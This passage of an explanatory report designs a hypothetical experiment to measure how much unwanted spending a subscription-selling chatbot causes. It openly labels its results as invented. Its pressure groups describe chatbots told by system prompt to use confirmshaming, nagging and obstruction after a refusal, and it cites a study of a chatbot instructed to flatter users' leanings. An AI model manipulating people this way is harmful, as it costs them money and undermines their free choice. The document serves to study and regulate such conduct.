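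The ranking is even less certain in a chat. The tactic that ranked first in the investment study has no real counterpart there, and the effect of hidden information depends on how many people ask about the price. The sales experiments also did not test criticizing rival products, which might matter a lot in conversation. The page results are therefore most useful for deciding what to test first. Obstruction and hidden information are sensible candidates, but a new experiment has to measure how strong they are when a chatbot uses them.

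## A worked design for a chatbot that sells a subscription

The experiment in this section would measure how much unwanted spending a chatbot causes when it sells a subscription. Nobody has run it, and its results are invented, but the sample sizes are based on acceptance rates in real experiments.

### The offer and the five groups

Researchers recruit adults for a paid survey about how they spend their evenings. After the survey, each participant earns a £20 bonus and sees an offer for a library of short audio stories at £2 a month. The subscription renews monthly until the participant cancels, and the charges come out of the bonus. Everyone receives the remaining money at the end, about six months later, so subscribing does not change the date of payment.

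The consent form says that the offer and the charges are real, that nobody can lose more than £14 of the bonus, and that the researchers will explain the full purpose at the end. At that point, they also refund the charges.

The library has to work, because the researchers want to know who uses it. Salvi and colleagues learned after collecting their data that they could not deliver the e-books they had promised, so they paid participants the retail price instead. That was a good solution for a single book, but if participants received cash instead of a subscription, the researchers would have no use or cancellations to record.

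A computer assigns each participant to a group when the offer appears. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) likewise assigned people as they arrived. The five groups provide the controls needed to separate conversation, fair argument and manipulation:

| Group | What participants encounter |
|---|---|
| Static page | The facts, the price and the renewal terms |
| Neutral chatbot | The same facts in answer to questions, with no recommendation |
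| Honest chatbot | True reasons to subscribe, the drawbacks, and acceptance of the first refusal |
| Mild pressure | The same reasons, then confirmshaming, nagging and obstruction at most once each after a refusal |
| Aggressive pressure | The same reasons, then the same three tactics up to three times each after a refusal |

The two pressure levels use the same tactics in different amounts, unlike the levels in Luguri and Strahilevitz's Study 1. The chatbots differ only in their system prompts. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) also changed only the system prompt to compare an ordinary chatbot with one instructed to make people feel confident about the choice they were leaning towards. Its conversations had to last between 2.5 and 4 minutes. A maximum makes sense for a sales chat too, but a minimum would be obstruction, because it would force people to stay with the seller after refusing.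 A "Decline" button therefore stays visible throughout and ends the offer at once.

Everyone sees the price and the renewal terms before paying, because participants spend real money. The design therefore can't test hidden information, one of the strongest tactics in the page experiments.

The model will sometimes not follow its instructions, so human readers should check a sample of its replies, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues did. If the model failed as often as their chatbot did, the measured effect of the tactics would be roughly 14 percent too small, and the researchers would need about a third more participants to detect it.

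### Assigning the cancellation process separately

A second random assignment splits each group in half. One half can cancel with a click, while the other must fill in a form, give a reason and confirm the request by email the next day. Before subscribing, everyone reads only that they can cancel online at any time, which is true for both halves.

A real company that sells aggressively may also make cancelling difficult, so we can't tell from its records which practice keeps people paying. Crossing the two assignments in a factorial design, as in Study 2, separates their effects and shows whether the two practices together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

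The crossed design also provides a check on the experiment. People decide whether to subscribe before they know which cancellation process they will face, so acceptance rates should be about the same in both halves of a group. A large gap would suggest a fault in the software or in the random assignment.

### Outcomes in a fixed order

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers register the following outcomes:

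1. **Verbal agreement:** the participant tells the chatbot that she wants the service. Two readers who do not know her group judge this from the transcript.
2. **Money committed:** she pays the first £2 on a page that is the same for every group.
3. **Recall:** ten minutes later, she says whether she subscribed, what it costs and whether it renews. People who declined answer the same questions.
4. **Use:** the server records whether she opens the library in each month.
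5. **Attempted and completed cancellation:** the server records both, with the dates.
6. **A neutral offer:** after six months, everyone still subscribed chooses between one more month for £2 and leaving, with equally easy buttons. The service ends for anyone who does not answer.

The order matters because some measurements affect later ones. A recall question in the second month would remind people that they were paying, and some who would otherwise have forgotten would cancel. The neutral offer comes last for the same reason.

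### How many people the experiment needs

Two decisions determine the sample size. The *significance level* is the risk of a false alarm that researchers accept when there is no difference, usually 5 percent, counting differences in either direction. *Power* is the chance of detecting a difference of a stated size if it exists, usually 80 percent. For two acceptance rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the number of people needed in each group is

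*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent significance level and 0.84 to 80 percent power. *Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Sources in Enugu and Anambra, Nigeria* used this formula to plan a comparison of medicine samples, but it applies to any two proportions.

For the mild pressure in Study 1, which raised acceptance from 11.3 to 25.8 percent, the part in square brackets is 0.292 and the squared difference is 0.021. Multiplying 7.84 by 0.292 and dividing by 0.021 gives about 109 people per group. The table adds two smaller effects:

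| Comparison | Acceptance rates | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Mild bundle, Study 1 | 11.3% and 25.8% | 109 |
| Confirmshaming text, Study 2 | 14.8% and 19.6% | 966 |
| Confirmshaming at the payment step, investment study | 7.9% and 11.3% | 1,174 |

The choice of formula matters little. *Statistical primer* gives a slightly longer one, which produces 112, 970 and 1,178. For rates of 10 and 30 percent it produces 62, the same figure that *Sample size determination and power analysis using the G*Power software* reports from a standard computer program.

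The size of the difference matters far more, because the formula squares it. The bundle's effect was about three times that of the confirmshaming text, so detecting the text's effect takes about nine times as many people. Published effects may also be larger than the true ones, since striking results are more likely to be published. If confirmshaming raised payments by 1.7 points instead of 3.4, each group would need about 4,330 people. Researchers therefore need a large experiment to test a single subtle tactic. They could instead test a bundle with fewer people, but they would not know which part of it worked.

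Detecting an effect on payment usually takes more people than detecting one on the first click. Detecting the effect of the grey "Reject" button in the investment study would take 77 people per group at the click and 304 at payment, because most people who click never pay. If confirmshaming really raised payments by 3.4 points in the same study, Zac and colleagues had only about a 40 percent chance of detecting it with some 450 people per group.

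Small chat studies have the same difficulty. With 30 people per group and one purchase decision each, a study that starts from 11.3 percent acceptance can reliably detect a rise only if acceptance reaches about 41 percent. Poonsiriwong and colleagues could detect smaller effects with groups of 30 because each participant made ten decisions under manipulation. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* gave each participant ten tasks and varied the chatbot between tasks. A subscription experiment cannot easily do the same, because someone who has just resisted a sales chatbot will treat the next one differently.

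Even 400 people per group can be too few. Salvi and colleagues chose that number to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, and their main effect was much larger. But when they warned participants about promoted books and labelled those books "Sponsored", the share who chose one fell only from 61.2 to 55.5 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so the warning and labels may have helped noticeably or not at all. Reliably detecting a fall of 5.7 points would take about 1,170 people per group.

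The illustration uses 1,200 people per group, or 6,000 in total. That is enough for one main comparison at the payment step, specified in advance. Drawing equally firm conclusions from four comparisons would take about 40 percent more people, using a common correction for multiple tests.

### Reading the invented results

Each of the 1,200 people in a group counts in the results, whatever she did after the offer appeared.

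| | Static page | Neutral chatbot | Honest chatbot | Mild pressure | Aggressive pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left during the offer | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 | 120 |
| Agreed in the chat | – | 180 | 270 | 300 | 420 |
| Paid the first £2 | 96 | 108 | 168 | 168 | 216 |
| Payment rate, dropouts as refusals | 8.0% | 9.0% | 14.0% | 14.0% | 18.0% |
| Payment rate without dropouts | 8.1% | 9.2% | 14.4% | 14.6% | 20.0% |
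| Buyers who knew the price and the renewal | 91 | 102 | 160 | 150 | 180 |
| Tried to cancel | 6 | 6 | 12 | 54 | 90 |
| Kept the service at the neutral offer | 72 | 84 | 132 | 84 | 78 |

Comparing the aggressive chatbot with the honest one shows how much manipulation added to sales. If dropouts are counted as refusals, the difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 7. Excluding dropouts raises the difference to 5.6 points, mainly because one in ten people talking to the aggressive chatbot dropped out.

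A stricter check makes the assumption least favourable to the finding, which is that all 36 people who left the honest chatbot would have paid and none of the 120 who left the aggressive one would have. The rates are then 17 percent for the honest chatbot and 18 percent for the aggressive one, a gap that chance could explain. The conclusion therefore depends on treating people who left as refusing, which is reasonable unless many of them lost their internet connection.

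More people agreed verbally under mild pressure than under honest persuasion (300 versus 270), but the payment rate was 14 percent in both groups.

#### Equal sales with opposite outcomes

The honest chatbot sold 60 more subscriptions than the neutral one, and 48 more people still had the service six months later. Few of its subscribers tried to cancel. This pattern suggests useful persuasion, since the chatbot apparently told people about something they turned out to like.

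Mild pressure also added 60 sales, but the same number of people kept the service as with the neutral chatbot. Attempts to cancel rose from 6 to 54. This pattern suggests manipulation, because the extra sales added no customers who wanted the service. Most buyers knew the price and the renewal terms, so pressure is a better explanation than confusion.

Both interpretations depend on the neutral group. If the stories were dull, many customers of the honest chatbot would also leave, and fair persuasion would look like manipulation. Here 84 of the 108 people who bought from the neutral chatbot kept the service, so the product was good enough for most people who chose it without encouragement.

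No single outcome is enough to show whether the chatbot manipulated people. Some people use a service only because they have paid for it, and others may subscribe freely but cancel later because they have less time. The researchers can be more confident in their interpretation when use, cancellation and responses to the neutral offer all support the same conclusion. If use rose but few people kept the service, the researchers should report mixed results.

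#### Unwanted spending per person offered

A monthly charge counts as unwanted if the customer did not open the library that month or had already tried to cancel. In the invented data, all buyers open the library in the first month. Those who want to leave try to cancel at the end of that month, while those who forget about the subscription pay for five more months. Everyone who can cancel with a click succeeds, but a third of those who face the longer process give up and also pay for five more months.

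Under mild pressure with the longer process, for example, 15 people forgot and 9 gave up. Together they paid £240 for 120 unwanted months. Across the 600 people in that half of the group who received the offer, this is an average of 40 pence per person.

| Unwanted spending per person offered | Static page | Neutral chatbot | Honest chatbot | Mild pressure | Aggressive pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
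| Cancel with a click | 15p | 15p | 20p | 25p | 40p |
| Longer process | 17p | 17p | 23p | 40p | 65p |

The honest chatbot caused more unwanted spending than the neutral one because it signed up more customers, so more people forgot to cancel. A rise in unwanted spending therefore doesn't prove manipulation.

The longer cancellation process added about 3 pence after honest persuasion but 15 pence after mild pressure. The same share of people who wanted to cancel gave up in both cases, but more people wanted to cancel after pressure. If real results looked like this, a regulator could prevent much of the harm from sales pressure by requiring easy cancellation, without having to decide which of a chatbot's sentences were manipulative.

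This measure omits the first £2 payment from people who soon tried to leave. With one-click cancellation, including it raises the figures to 22 pence for the honest chatbot and 34 pence for mild pressure. The researchers should report both versions, since the first payment may be a mistake or the price of a fair trial.

The estimate of obstruction would be imprecise. Only 27 people under mild pressure faced the longer process and tried to cancel, and 9 of them gave up. With so few people, the true share who give up could be below 20 percent or above 50. Researchers who care mainly about obstruction should give everyone the subscription at the start and vary only the cancellation process.

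### Influence over months and changes of model

Participants use the sales chatbot once, whereas many people use the same assistant for months and come to rely on its advice. Salvi and colleagues name the single session as a limit of their study, and say that repeated contact could strengthen persuasion or make people more sceptical. To find out, researchers would have to assign some people to use an ordinary assistant for several months before it made the offer, and others to start using it on the day of the offer. An assistant that had learned a person's habits could also choose products and arguments to suit her better than a new chatbot could.

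The neutral offer would also miss manipulation that leaves a lasting false belief. A chatbot selling identity-theft protection might exaggerate the danger so much that customers were still worried six months later and gladly kept paying. The results would look like useful persuasion. For such products, researchers should also ask people how likely they think the danger is and compare their answers with the real risk.

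Finally, spending a bonus may feel less serious than spending wages. This probably raises acceptance in every group and may also make people slower to cancel.

The company that provides the model can update or withdraw it during recruitment, and the same system prompt may then produce different behaviour. If the researchers fill all five groups at the same rate, each group gets a similar mix of old and new versions and the comparison stays fair, but the result is an average over both versions and may describe neither. If they recruited one group after the others, they could not separate the effect of the new version from the effect of the sales method.

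The safest solution is for the researchers to run the model themselves, so that nobody else can change it. Otherwise they should record the model version with every reply and recruit quickly. Salvi and colleagues completed their first study, with 1,209 people, in eight days. At that pace, recruiting 6,000 people would take about 40 days, which is long enough for a provider to update the model.

Researchers can also randomly assign several models within every group. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* did this with two models, and Salvi and colleagues did it with five. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between their models, but only about 80 people per group talked to each model, so the study could reliably detect only differences of 20 points or more. That result is too weak to justify treating two versions as interchangeable. If researchers cannot avoid an update, they should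 report the results before and after it separately, even though each part will be less precise. Updates after recruitment do not affect the experiment, because the chatbot plays no part in how people use or cancel the subscription.
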